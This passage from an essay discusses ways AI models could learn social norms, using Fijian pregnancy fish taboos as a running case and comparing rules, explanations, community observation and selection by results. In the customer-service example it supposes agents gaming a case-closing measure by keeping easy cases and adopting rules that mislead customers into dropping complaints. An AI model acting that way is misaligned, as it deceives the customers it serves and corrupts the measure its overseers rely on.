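Suppose a developer trained a model on the taboos along with the villagers' own idea of "poison fish", and a pregnant woman asked it whether she could eat shark. Villagers don't count shark as a poison fish, so a model that reasoned well from this explanation might tell her she could, while a model that had learned only the rule would tell her to avoid it. If a model can work out rules from the reasons for them, as Anthropic hopes, it can also drop a useful rule when the reasons are incomplete.

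A developer who doesn't know the norm's function can still give the model reasons to defer to it. The training documents might explain that mothers have kept the taboo for generations, that a mistake could harm a baby, and that other food is available. The model could then weigh the risk of dropping the norm against the burden of keeping it. It would also need to know which reasons are established and which are guesses, or it may treat a guess as the norm's whole purpose.

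Deference has a price, since it also preserves useless taboos such as the one on octopus.

### Learning from the people who live by a norm

A model with the normative competence that Hadfield proposes could preserve functions that nobody understands, because it would take its norms from the community as it is now. If a camp acquires freezers and people gradually stop scolding hunters who keep their meat, a model that tracks these reactions will change its advice too, even if nobody explains the change. It also wouldn't need to rely on its own estimates of local norms, which tend to understate the differences between societies.

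It is hard for an AI agent to tell which behaviour the community enforces. Wynn and colleagues' agents copied members' private habits along with the rules. Institutions could make this easier. Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 2012 that a legal order needs a shared, public way of classifying acts as acceptable or not, which lets ordinary people coordinate their enforcement. An AI agent unsure whether a sharing rule covers honey could consult an institution that classifies acts this way before acting, as a person might ask a village council.

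A council's ruling would settle what the community accepts, but the community may accept something harmful. An agent that joined a village when foot binding was most common would have learned to recommend it. The approach also depends on people continuing to uphold and revise their own norms. If most members of a community were agents that learned by watching one another, they could keep enforcing a failed rule without anyone going hungry and noticing that it had failed.

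### Selecting norms by their results

Developers could instead give different norms to different groups of agents and copy the norms of the groups that do best. They wouldn't need to know why a norm works, but they would need a good measure of success. Suppose a company runs 40 teams of customer service agents, each with its own rule about passing on difficult cases. If the company copies the rules of the individual agents that close the most cases, it will favour agents that keep the easy ones. Copying the rules of the teams that close the most cases would favour cooperation within a team, but perhaps also rules that mislead customers into dropping their complaints.

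The company also has to keep the teams' rules distinct and make sure that the model's own rewriting isn't what changes them.

Developers can learn what a norm does from simulated agents only if the simulation includes the relevant facts. A simulated reef, for example, contains toxins only if a programmer adds them, so developers would need data about real people to discover the function of a taboo like the Fijian one.

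Testing whether the taboos work could take a lot of data. The Yasawa figures imply that roughly 5.2% of pregnancies involve fish poisoning without the taboos and 3.2% with them. At those rates, a study would need about 1,600 pregnancies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A village with ten pregnancies a year would take 320 years to provide that many. A model that advised women in 320 such villages could gather the data in one year, if the women reported what happened to them. But half of them would have to give up the taboos, and about 32 more women would be poisoned than if everyone had kept them.

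### The same fish under each approach

The table shows how models trained in these ways would probably advise a pregnant woman on Yasawa Island if the written rules included only the taboos that most women keep.

| Training | Shark | Octopus | An unfamiliar large predatory fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | Avoid | Eat | No rule applies |
| Rules and the "poison fish" explanation | May say eat | Eat | May say eat |
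| Rules and the toxin explanation | Avoid | Eat | Avoid |
| Learning from the village | Avoid | Depends on whom it observes | Avoid, if villagers class it as "sliced fish" |
| Selection by results | Avoid, once there is enough data | Eat, once there is enough data | No data yet |

The toxin explanation leads to the best advice on all three, but it wasn't available until scientists had identified the toxins. Until a norm has an explanation that good, a developer could train the model to follow local practice, tell it that the reason is unknown, and compare outcomes between people who already keep the norm and people who don't. These comparisons provide weaker evidence than an experiment, since women who ignore a taboo may differ from the others in many ways, but they don't require any woman to give up a norm that might be protecting her.
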